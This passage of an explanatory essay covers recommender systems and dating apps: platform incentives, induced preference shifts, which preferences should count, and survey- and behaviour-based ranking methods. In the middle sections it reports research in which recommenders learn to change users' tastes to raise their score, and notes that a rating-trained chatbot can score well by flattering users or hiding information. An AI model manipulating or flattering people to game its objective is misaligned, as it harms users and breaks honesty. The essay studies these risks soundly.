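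But under Known's scheme, a woman who meets her future husband on her first date pays $15, and one who has ten disappointing dates pays $150. Known profits most from matches that look promising enough to accept and then fail. Profiles predict whom people will agree to meet better than whom they will like, so even an honest service could be good at arranging dates and poor at finding people its customers like. A fee charged after a couple has been together for a year would be closer to what customers want, but they could avoid it by not telling the company they were still together.

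A free dating service inside a larger business may have a weaker reason to keep single people on it. Facebook Dating, which has more than 21.5 million daily users according to the L.A. Times, doesn't charge for its AI matchmaking features. If Joan finds a partner there, she stops using the dating service but will probably stay on Facebook. But Meta, which owns both, gains if she spends more time browsing profiles, so its incentives still differ from hers.

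### What the loss of users shows

Amadon goes further than saying that dating apps have mixed incentives. She says companies have spent most of two decades designing and rebuilding them "to not work". She is selling a rival product, and the example above shows that her accusation doesn't follow from the business model alone, because a company could make more money from bad matching only if its customers put up with it.

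Many users seem to have stopped using or paying for dating apps. In March 2026 Tinder had 7% fewer monthly users than a year earlier. Its parent company, Match Group, said the decline was slowing as it revamped the app. Bumble's paying users fell 21% to 3.2 million over the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the company planned to drop swiping in some markets.

Some of those people presumably left because they found partners, and the totals don't separate them from people who gave up. But successful users leave every year, so success alone would explain a fall only if the apps had become better at matching or fewer new people had joined. The L.A. Times describes years of frustration with endless swiping and small talk, which makes a rise in d more likely than a rise in s. If so, these companies are now closer to the impatient case in the table, where better matching would be profitable.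 That gives them a reason to improve their apps, but it isn't evidence that they previously made them worse on purpose.

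## If a system changes what people want, which preferences should count?

Even a company with good incentives has to decide which of its users' preferences to satisfy, and its software may be changing those preferences. Suppose Joan joins a music service because she likes folk. A year later, she listens mostly to dance music that the service introduced her to. She is satisfied, but she might have been just as satisfied with folk. Whether she is better off for using the service depends on which of her tastes should count.

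### How planning ahead can change tastes

A recommender that maximises only the next click gains nothing from changing a user's tastes, but one that plans ahead might. Suppose Joan plays five songs a day if a music service recommends folk and two if it recommends dance music. After three days of dance music, her taste shifts and she plays eight dance songs a day. Over ten days, recommending folk produces 50 plays and recommending dance music produces 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62. A recommender trained to maximise plays over ten days could therefore learn to recommend dance music, even if its designers never meant to change anyone's taste.

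When a recommender changes what its users want, the change is called an induced preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why some tastes are worth more to a platform than others. The platform may have more content that suits them, or people may engage more when their tastes are strong than when they are mild. Predictable users are also easier to please, because the recommender can guess what they will choose. Ordinary engagement measures don't account for these shifts, so a system could replace all of a user's tastes and still score well if she stayed engaged.

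Carroll and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated users who started with similar tastes. The users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable. A recommender trained to plan ahead pushed the users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly.

The researchers then trained other recommenders with a penalty for changing tastes. The table shows engagement scored by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

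| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender got the most engagement by showing people things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and raised both other scores. But the penalty works by adding those two scores to the training target, so their increase shows that the training succeeded but doesn't show that users were better off.

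A company would not know its users' real tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from the simulated users' past choices. The model overestimated how well the recommender without the penalty would do, but still ranked the one with the penalty higher. A company could use such a model to check a new recommender before releasing it. The company would have to assume it knew how tastes lead to choices, although the method tolerated some error in that assumption.

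All these results come from simulations in which the researchers assumed that people's tastes adapt to recommendations and gave the recommender an incentive to change those tastes. The simulations show what could happen if people behave this way, but not whether they do. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues said that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Studies of real people support parts of this account. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. OkCupid's false match scores and the habit-forming apps in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment provide similar evidence. But none of this shows that a recommender learned to change people's tastes because doing so served its objective. A more direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender that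 optimises for immediate results or one that plans ahead, then later offer both groups the same choices to see whether their tastes had diverged.

### One case scored in three ways

An AI system's reward function is the rule that scores its actions, ideally according to what a person wants. If the system can change what the person wants, it can change its own score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him believe them, and he returns to his original views if it stops. The table shows how he would score each action.

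| Bob's current view | No conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Not a believer | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts five times. The next table gives its total score under each rule if it never shows Bob conspiracy theories and if it always does.

| Preferences that count | Never | Always | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, if Bob starts as a non-believer | 50 | −500 | Leaves him alone |
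| Initial, if Bob starts as a believer | −500 | 500 | Keeps him a believer |
| Current, if Bob starts as a non-believer | 50 | 300 | Converts him |
| Final, if Bob starts as a non-believer | 50 | 500 | Converts him |

When current preferences count, the first exposure loses 100 points, but Bob is a believer by the second and gives each of the remaining four 100 points. Conversion therefore produces a net gain from the third round onwards. When final preferences count, it produces a net gain even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, since the chatbot can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

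Counting initial preferences protects Bob if he starts as a non-believer. If he starts as a believer, though, the system will keep him one, and would even convert him back if he changed his mind by chance. Counting initial preferences can also mean making a change that the person will regret. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. A system that counts only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

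Bob's case depends on adding scores from before and after his conversion as if they were on the same scale. If the non-believing Bob disliked exposure ten times as much, a system that counts current preferences would leave him alone for all five rounds. But multiplying the believer's scores would give his preferences more weight in the same way, so rescaling doesn't settle whose preferences should prevail.

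Limiting how far ahead the system plans isn't a reliable solution either. It would protect Bob if current preferences count and the system acts no more than twice. But clickbait, such as a misleading headline, gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system would favour it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that plan further ahead.

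They compare eight rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules allows a plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Under this rule, the system would not make things worse in the view of either version of Bob, but it could do nothing for him.

Doing nothing isn't always best. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to now, but once she has more energy, she will want it to urge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with urging in place of conspiracy theories. Someone could reasonably want the system to leave Bob alone and urge Diana to exercise, but no rule based only on the scores can do both.

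The scores leave out relevant facts, for instance that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. A designer who added those facts would still have to decide how much truth and health should count against what a person wants.

### Why behaviour can't settle the question

More data might seem likely to show which preferences are the real ones. But to infer what someone wants from what she does, an observer has to assume something about how she makes mistakes. A common assumption in AI is that people usually choose what is best for them and that their errors are random. For two options, it can be written as:

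P(A) / P(B) = e^(β × (value of A − value of B))

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose that at midnight Joan keeps scrolling nine times out of ten instead of going to bed. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, scrolling is worth 2.2 points more to her than sleep. If β is 0.5, it is worth 4.4 points more. If β is −1, meaning that she tends to choose what is worse for her, sleep is worth 2.2 points more. All three explanations fit her behaviour equally well. The usual model rules out the third by assuming that β is positive, so it counts scrolling as something she likes even though she regrets it every morning.

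*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It divides an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching Joan for longer wouldn't help.

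Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't work out people's goals from their behaviour just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. If Joan pursues a goal with some planner, reversing both the goal and the planner predicts the same behaviour and makes the explanation hardly any more complicated. Some absurd explanations are also about as simple as any can be, such as that she has no goals, or that her only goal is to do exactly what she does. They argue less formally that a sensible account of her goals and biases would be more complicated than these.

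People still judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that software needs such assumptions too. The two-system model assumes that only the reflective side's satisfaction counts. Asking Joan whether she would rather go to bed is useful, but a designer must still assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants.

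### Which standard should a designer choose?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) write in *Like It or Not* that research on recommenders has neglected the question of which preferences should count. Researchers usually justify recommenders on the grounds that these systems estimate people's preferences and recommend things that satisfy them, which makes satisfying preferences the measure of welfare. But Khosrowi and Beck argue that most of the research has no clear theory of which preferences matter for welfare or how preferences relate to choices.

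**Current preferences.** If the system satisfies the preferences Joan has now, nobody else gets to tell her she is mistaken. The strongest objection is that this standard ignores where her preferences came from. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. It cites Amartya Sen among the critics who reject revealed preference as a measure of benefit. When the system produces the preference, this standard would justify what happened to Bob.

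Some economists, such as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, would still judge welfare by choices but set aside those made in suspect conditions. A service could, for example, ignore Joan's scrolling after midnight. Edelman and colleagues reply that choices can't show which conditions are suspect, so someone has to make that judgment on other grounds. Excluding the scrolling also doesn't reveal what she would value instead.

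**Reflective preferences.** If Bob would reject the conspiracy theories once he knew the facts, counting his reflective preferences would rule out his conversion. But such preferences are hard to work out. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. A real service could only survey Bob carefully or talk with him at length, and his answer could depend on what it told him first. Two equally thoughtful versions of Joan might also disagree about whether to have children without either making a mistake.

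**Felt wellbeing.** A service could instead try to make people feel better, whatever they say they want. Carroll and colleagues show how this could go wrong using the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about health instead of encouraging her to eat well, because soothing her works better. She ends up happily eating fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self. People also care about things besides how they feel. Joan, for example, might be willing to date only people who share her religion.

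Felt wellbeing is still useful when the main question is whether an outing will be worth the trouble. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a recommender that suggests an outing only if its benefit is likely enough to outweigh the trouble of getting there.

Suppose a dating service expects Joan to get 5 points of enjoyment from meeting a man across town and 4 from meeting one nearby. Both estimates have a standard deviation of 3, and the journeys would subtract 4 points and 1 point. If the estimates follow a bell curve, there is a 63% chance that her enjoyment will at least make up for the journey to the first man and an 84% chance for the second. A service that required 80% would suggest only the second, and if he were unavailable it would suggest nobody. Uğurel and Yabe tested their approach only on simulated travellers.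 The approach also depends on an estimate of what Joan will enjoy, so it doesn't settle what to do if the service is changing her tastes.

**Shared norms.** In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each AI system should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, rather than people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

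This proposal has the advantage that it can treat Bob and Diana differently. People could agree that a personal trainer may urge a reluctant client to exercise, but that a video service may not mislead its viewers, even if they come to enjoy it. They could also agree that a matchmaker must not exaggerate how well two people suit each other. But a norm can be unfair even if people agree on it. A community might decide that matchmakers should never introduce people of different religions, which would suit Joan but not a neighbour who wants to marry outside her religion. If the neighbour can veto the rule, the community may not reach an agreement.

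### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want software to represent why people care about things as well as what they choose, using what they call thick models of value. These models should distinguish lasting values from passing tastes and addictions, represent commitments that people share, and help apply a value in a new situation. For example, an assistant might find out that someone asking for health advice wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life.

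A thick model might record that Joan likes folk music because she sings it with friends. That would be a reason not to replace folk with dance music, even if the change led her to play more songs. The service could also suggest dance classes, which her listening history alone would give little reason to do.

Edelman and colleagues think a user's written reasons are too loose to replace a thick model, because plain text can mix values with slogans and doesn't specify how to reason from one situation to another. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say.

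Edelman and colleagues' objection to the economists also applies to their own thick models. Classifying Joan's singing as a value and her midnight scrolling as an addiction already involves a judgment about how she should live. Making that judgment explicit is an improvement because she can see it and disagree. But it could still be wrong, and a system that discusses her values with her might also influence them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and that few exist.

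### Is it paternalistic to choose a standard?

Any standard other than current preferences can be criticized as paternalistic, meaning that it overrides someone's wishes for her own good. Diana may have an excellent reason to stay on the sofa, and a trainer that trusts only the preferences she has when she feels energetic would ignore it. The criticism is more serious when a company overrides people's wishes, since it may profit from deciding what its customers really want.

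A common reply is that every ranking already favours some standard. Some post has to come first in Joan's feed, and if the company chooses the one she is most likely to click on, it favours her impulses over her plans. Random recommendations wouldn't be neutral either, because they would favour whatever was most plentiful. According to a post on the website of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, even the name "recommender system", which dates from 1997, has obscured these systems' influence on what people prefer.

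The reply is right that designers can't avoid choosing, but their choices aren't all equally paternalistic. If a service ranks a documentary above a comedy, Joan can still scroll down to the comedy, but she can't if the service hides it. A company also interferes less if it tells her which standard it uses and lets her change it than if it does neither. Induced shifts in taste are more troubling than a ranking she dislikes, because a person who can't tell that a service is changing her tastes has little chance to object.

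Advance consent would help with some of these cases. On a day when she has energy, Diana could ask her trainer to urge her on when she is tired, while keeping the right to cancel with a day's notice. The phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, since changes to them took effect the next day. Bob probably wouldn't agree in advance to become a conspiracy theorist. Consent gives people's earlier preferences some authority, and the right to cancel keeps those preferences from binding them forever.

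But consent works only for changes that people can foresee. Joan couldn't have agreed in advance to like dance music if she had never given it much thought, and asking her permission before every unfamiliar song would be absurd. A service could instead tell her that her recommendations have shifted towards dance music and offer to restore the earlier mix. If she declines, she might really prefer dance music, or the service might have changed her taste so much that she no longer wants to go back.

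## How can a system combine what people say with what they do?

Once a designer has decided which preferences should count, the system still has to estimate them. Most designs that combine stated and revealed preferences use a few explicit answers to interpret a much larger record of clicks and visits. Some of these designs run on platforms with millions of users, while others have worked only on simulated people.

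### Predicting survey answers

A common method is to ask a small random sample of users about a post they have just seen, for instance whether it was worth their time. A model then learns to predict the answer for everyone else, much as it would predict a click, and the platform adds the prediction to the post's score:

score = engagement score + w × P(worth the user's time)

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where staff from seven large platforms shared their experience. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers.

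Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a column attacking dog owners scored higher in Joan's feed than a friend's photo of his garden. Suppose a survey model predicts a 65% chance that she would call the photo worth her time and a 50% chance for the column.

| | Photograph | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Total with a survey weight of 1 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Total with a survey weight of 3 | 2.12 | 2.06 |

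The photograph ranks higher once w exceeds about 2.6. If the model's predictions for the two posts were further apart, at 80% and 40%, a weight of 1 would be enough.

A model with a correlation of 0.2 will seldom make such clear predictions. If people say that 60% of posts are worth their time, the predictions of a well-calibrated model this weak will typically be only about ten percentage points above or below that average. The platform must then give those predictions a large weight for the survey to matter, which also gives the model's mistakes more influence.

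Weak predictions can still help a platform that has many posts to choose from. If the predictions followed a bell curve and the platform picked the ten posts with the highest predictions out of 1,000, about 86% of its choices would be worth the user's time. The real gain would be smaller, because engagement also counts towards the score. The survey covers only posts that the existing ranking showed, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest. Several platforms told the workshop that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, and might need extra survey data to correct this.

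### Who answers, and what the question means

A random survey can represent users more evenly than clicks do, because a small number of very active users produce most clicks. But people can ignore a survey. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether a post was worthwhile, and half of them think it was. If 30% of that half answer and only 10% of the others do, the platform receives 150 positive answers and 50 negative ones, and concludes that 75% of people found the post worthwhile.

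This would hardly affect the ranking if it happened equally with every post, since all the scores would rise together. It matters when the pattern differs between subjects, for example if annoyed readers are especially likely to answer questions about politics. A platform can give more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond, but it can't see whether the people who ignored a particular question liked the post.

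The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether they asked if a post made someone angry or if it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Many posts are good enough to count as "worth your time". YouTube once used a scale that started at "not good" and had four grades of praise above it, which at least separates the good videos from the excellent ones.

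Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for ranking short videos. Its survey asks a random selection of viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). The answers should help the system distinguish a film Joan cares about from one that merely held her attention. But celebrity gossip may match her interests very well even if she wishes she watched less of it, so a high score wouldn't show that, on reflection, she would endorse the recommendation.

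A company can also choose a question for its consequences. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms can test different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason to use the question, but it makes the answers a poor independent check on the decision. The same problem arises when a platform tries 20 questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits, because the answers then serve mostly as another predictor of return visits.

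### What happened on real feeds

In 2020 Facebook ran a 15-day test in which its ranking of political content also used predictions of whether people would call a post "worth your time." Views of misinformation fell by 12%. This suggests the answers contained information that the engagement predictions had missed, although it doesn't show that people were happier with the feed.

Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term user retention. Other surveys had not, and in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Meta has since said that its new model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. If it is right, platforms have a commercial reason to use surveys.

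How long a test runs can decide which ranking wins. Platforms typically test a change for a week or two before launching it. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered within three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content for a random group of users, they were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. A two-week test would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases. These changes used ratings of content quality, not users' survey answers, but a survey-based ranking that loses some clicks at first could fail a short test for the same reason.

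Platforms have found it much harder to improve how people feel about their lives. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 0.05 effect, so a small study that finds nothing is weak evidence of no effect. For the same reason, a company can't sensibly use life satisfaction to choose between two minor changes to a feed.

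### Inferring value from one clear signal

A platform can replace a survey with explicit feedback that a few users already give. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. They assumed that users who pressed "See less often" on a notification did not value it. They call such a signal an anchor and use it to work out how much value other actions imply.

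A simplified version shows how one rarely used button can say something about everybody. Suppose 4% of people who don't value a notification press the button, whatever else they do, and people who value it never press it. Then, among the notifications that people click:

share unwanted = share that get "See less often" / 0.04

If people press the button on 2.8% of the notifications they click, 70% of those notifications were unwanted, so a click implies only a 30% chance that the user valued the notification.

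But people often have to open a notification to find out whether they want it. Those who click and are disappointed may press the button 8% of the time. In that case, the same 2.8% means that only 35% of the clicked notifications were unwanted, so a click implies a 65% chance that the person wanted the notification. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption about how looking at a notification affects the use of the button.

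Milli and colleagues encountered this problem. Their model initially gave each notification a 50% chance of being valuable. The table shows how certain actions changed that estimate, depending on whether the model allowed for people looking before they pressed the button.

| Action | Chance of value, ignoring this | Chance of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 32% | 65% |
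| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Following a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

The model can also account for combinations of actions, which an ordinary weighted sum can't. The estimated chance of value was 91% when a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app. It was 64% when she clicked the notification from within the app, probably because she was already using Twitter and might have stayed anyway.

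These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that nobody valued notifications sent at random and that people valued half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They judged the results by whether the order of the actions seemed reasonable. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a stronger test, but they did not do this.

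The figure for replies is also doubtful, because people who reply in anger may never press "See less often", and the model then counts their replies as strong evidence of value. "Value" in this model roughly means the absence of whatever makes people press that button. A designer could choose a different anchor, but some obvious ones, such as favourites, are worse. People favourite tweets to save them for later or to end a conversation politely, so a favourite doesn't reliably mean that they valued the tweet.

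Facebook has reported better evidence that rare negative signals are useful. Its users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. A platform needs some protection against people who report or reject posts to hurt an opponent. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or give less weight to users who seem to be acting together.

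### Learning from return visits

A platform could also learn from whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, builds on the distinction between impulse and reflection. It assumes that a session with strong impulsive appeal makes people likely to return soon, but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

In their model, each past visit raises the current rate of visits by

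a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁ × t) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂ × t)

where t is the time since that visit. The average number of further visits that it directly causes is a₁ through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The values b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which these effects fade, and the model assumes that b₁ is larger.

Suppose time is measured in days, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. An evening of celebrity gossip causes 0.4 more visits through impulse and 0.1 more through usefulness, while an evening of repair videos causes 0.1 more through impulse and 0.4 more through usefulness. Each evening causes 0.5 more visits in total, but the timing of those visits differs.

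| Further visits caused | Gossip | Repair videos |
|---|---|---|
| In the first six hours | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| After the first day | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A platform that measured only the next six hours would rank the gossip higher. It could instead compare many sessions with the visits that followed, estimate the effects of impulse and usefulness separately, and rank content by usefulness alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works with enough data if their model is correct. In their simulations, the method found the most useful items, while ranking by impulse and usefulness together lost almost half of the available benefit even when the two conflicted only slightly.

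The method may need more data than one person can supply. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling people who behave alike, which would help but assumes that the platform already knows whose tastes are similar. Their proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, and most feeds would violate that condition.

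A more basic objection concerns habit. The method can separate impulse from usefulness only because their effects fade at different speeds. When Agarwal and colleagues made the speeds equal, their estimates of what the user found useful became very inaccurate. Their model also leaves out long-term addictive behaviour. Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment suggests that habits can last for weeks. A platform using this method could therefore mistake a lasting habit for lasting benefit and recommend more of whatever caused the habit.

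Return visits shouldn't be the only evidence that users benefit, because a platform could maximise them with gossip. Asking a sample of returning users whether they were glad they came back would help to distinguish those who benefit from those who return out of habit.

### Enrichment, temptation and what else people could be doing

Even if a platform knew exactly how much each item would benefit someone, recommending the most beneficial items might not help. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) mention that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there were fewer other things to do.

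They give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the person gets out of the item, and temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest value of

λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

where λ is the weight they put on enrichment. They are choosing between what the platform recommends and whatever else is available, such as another app or going to bed. The platform should therefore recommend the item with the highest

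P(chosen) × u + P(not chosen) × value of the alternative

Suppose λ is 0.25 for Joan, and the appeal of her alternative has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show her average benefit from each recommendation if the alternative were bad television, worth 2 to her, or revision for an evening class, worth 8.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Chance she picks it | Benefit if the alternative is television | Benefit if it is revision |
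|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 11% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 84% | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Prank videos | 1 | 9 | 98% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The popular science show is the best recommendation if she would otherwise be watching television, because she will watch it. If she ought to be revising, the best recommendation is the documentary, mainly because she will ignore it and get on with her work. A platform that earns money from viewing has little reason to recommend the documentary in that case.

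Recommending all three would make things worse, because Joan would pick the prank videos and get no benefit from the better options. An extra option can do a great deal of harm here if it is tempting enough, whereas in a standard model it can't hurt because people can ignore it.

To use this method, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, because people reflect more when they rate something. If Joan gives documentaries high ratings but seldom picks them, the platform infers that they are enriching but not very tempting. The platform also needs to know how worthwhile her alternatives are, and the researchers suggest using a short survey to find out.

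In simulations, their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's content was better for people than their alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. A system that relies only on stated preferences can therefore do worse than one that relies only on behaviour, even when the ratings are accurate.

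The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were recommended or turned down, so they simulated those data. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, fitted their model to the combined data, and then treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared methods. Their method did better than the others, but it had an advantage because it was designed for people who behave exactly as the model describes. The test shows that the calculations can run on realistic ratings, but not that real viewers would be better off.

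The approach suits services like Netflix, where choosing one film means not watching another, better than social feeds, where people see a post almost as soon as the system recommends it. For feeds, *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes two modules, one that promotes engagement and one that discourages long sessions. This reduced addictive behaviour in simulated users. Many of them left the platform altogether in an early version, but the researchers prevented this by letting each module learn from the other's results. Some long sessions are worthwhile, however, and the design has no way to identify which ones people were glad of.

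### Letting users adjust the ranking

All of these methods estimate what people want. A platform can instead let people change the ranking themselves. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 young Americans, who suggested a slider for how varied a feed should be, a choice between algorithms, and a way to sort posts by reliability. One complained that existing controls are hidden in the settings.

Kim and colleagues chose interviewees whose stated and revealed preferences differed, so the interviews can't show how common such a gap is. To find them, the researchers gave people a minute to scroll through eight posts and react to any they liked. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who had reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post no more than one coin counted as having a gap. An even division would have given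 each post 1.25 coins, so a person with no strong preferences could easily qualify.

In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary user. Most put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. They included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did, which is some evidence against the fear that people who control their feeds will see only their own side. But participants were choosing for somebody else, and Joan might give an imaginary student balanced news and still want jokes for herself.

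Two participants deliberately built a feed to keep people on the site. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but ended up with something close to the engagement ranking, because they didn't know which news sources were reliable. A slider marked "reliability" would help them only if someone else had rated the sources accurately.

Few people use the controls they have. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users touched any control other than following accounts, although one had increased use as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent. Defaults also strongly affect what people choose. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when it was visible by default, but when it was hidden by default, 35% left it hidden. The other 65% evidently turned the count back on, so people will use a control if they notice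 it and care about the result.

Users could write instructions, such as "less politics until Sunday", to express wishes that no slider covers. Some workshop participants thought software that can interpret ordinary language might make this practical. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. The platform would also need enough information about each post to follow the instruction.

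Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. A chronological feed is the simplest way to comply, but it may not be what people want either. When Facebook and Instagram gave users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual rankings penalized low-quality content. A platform could avoid some of this without profiling the reader by ranking posts according to how worthwhile surveyed users in general found them.

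### What a dating service could do

A dating service has far fewer explicit answers to learn from than a feed, and a bad recommendation can waste an evening. The service could start by treating fewer preferences as absolute. If Joan sets three unrelated limits that each exclude 60% of men, only 64 out of every 1,000 remain. For each limit, the service could ask whether she would refuse to meet an otherwise suitable man outside it. She would probably say yes about religion, and the service should respect that. If she says no about age, the service can lower the scores of men outside her age limit instead of excluding them.

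Suppose the service estimates a 60% chance that Joan would accept an introduction to the 46-year-old electrician and, if they met, a 22% chance that both would want a second date. For a 38-year-old man, the figures are 80% and 15%. The overall chance that both would want a second date is then 13.2% for the electrician and 12% for the younger man. That difference is too small to trust, but the estimates give the service no reason to exclude the electrician.

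Anwar and colleagues' result about extra options is also a reason to show Joan fewer profiles at once. If striking photographs tempt her most, a longer list is more likely to contain one that distracts her from someone she would enjoy meeting. A shorter list also gives her fewer profiles to compare side by side, and Hsee's experiments suggest that such comparisons can mislead people. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from simulated film viewers and students pricing CD players. Shortening the list also doesn't improve the matches on it, and if the service chooses badly, Joan has fewer chances to correct its mistake.

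Learning from what people say after they meet would probably be the most useful change. A service could ask both people privately whether they enjoyed the date and would like another, then train its model to predict those answers instead of swipes. The service should put less trust in the reasons people give for their answers.

The service would have to adjust ratings for who gave them. Suppose Ben's dates give him an average of 4 out of 9 and give other men an average of 3, while Adam's dates give him 6 and other men 7. Adam has the higher average, but Ben did better relative to how his dates rate other men. Missing answers would also be a problem, because people who have found a partner or given up on the service have little reason to fill in a form.

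Joan might swipe on thousands of profiles in a year but go on only 20 dates, so her reports on those dates would reveal little about her particular taste. Reports pooled from all members would mostly show who is generally good company. This would be useful, especially if someone's photographs are misleading or he is rude to everyone he meets. But the service would also need to limit how often it recommended its most popular members.

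## Does talking to an AI solve the elicitation problem?

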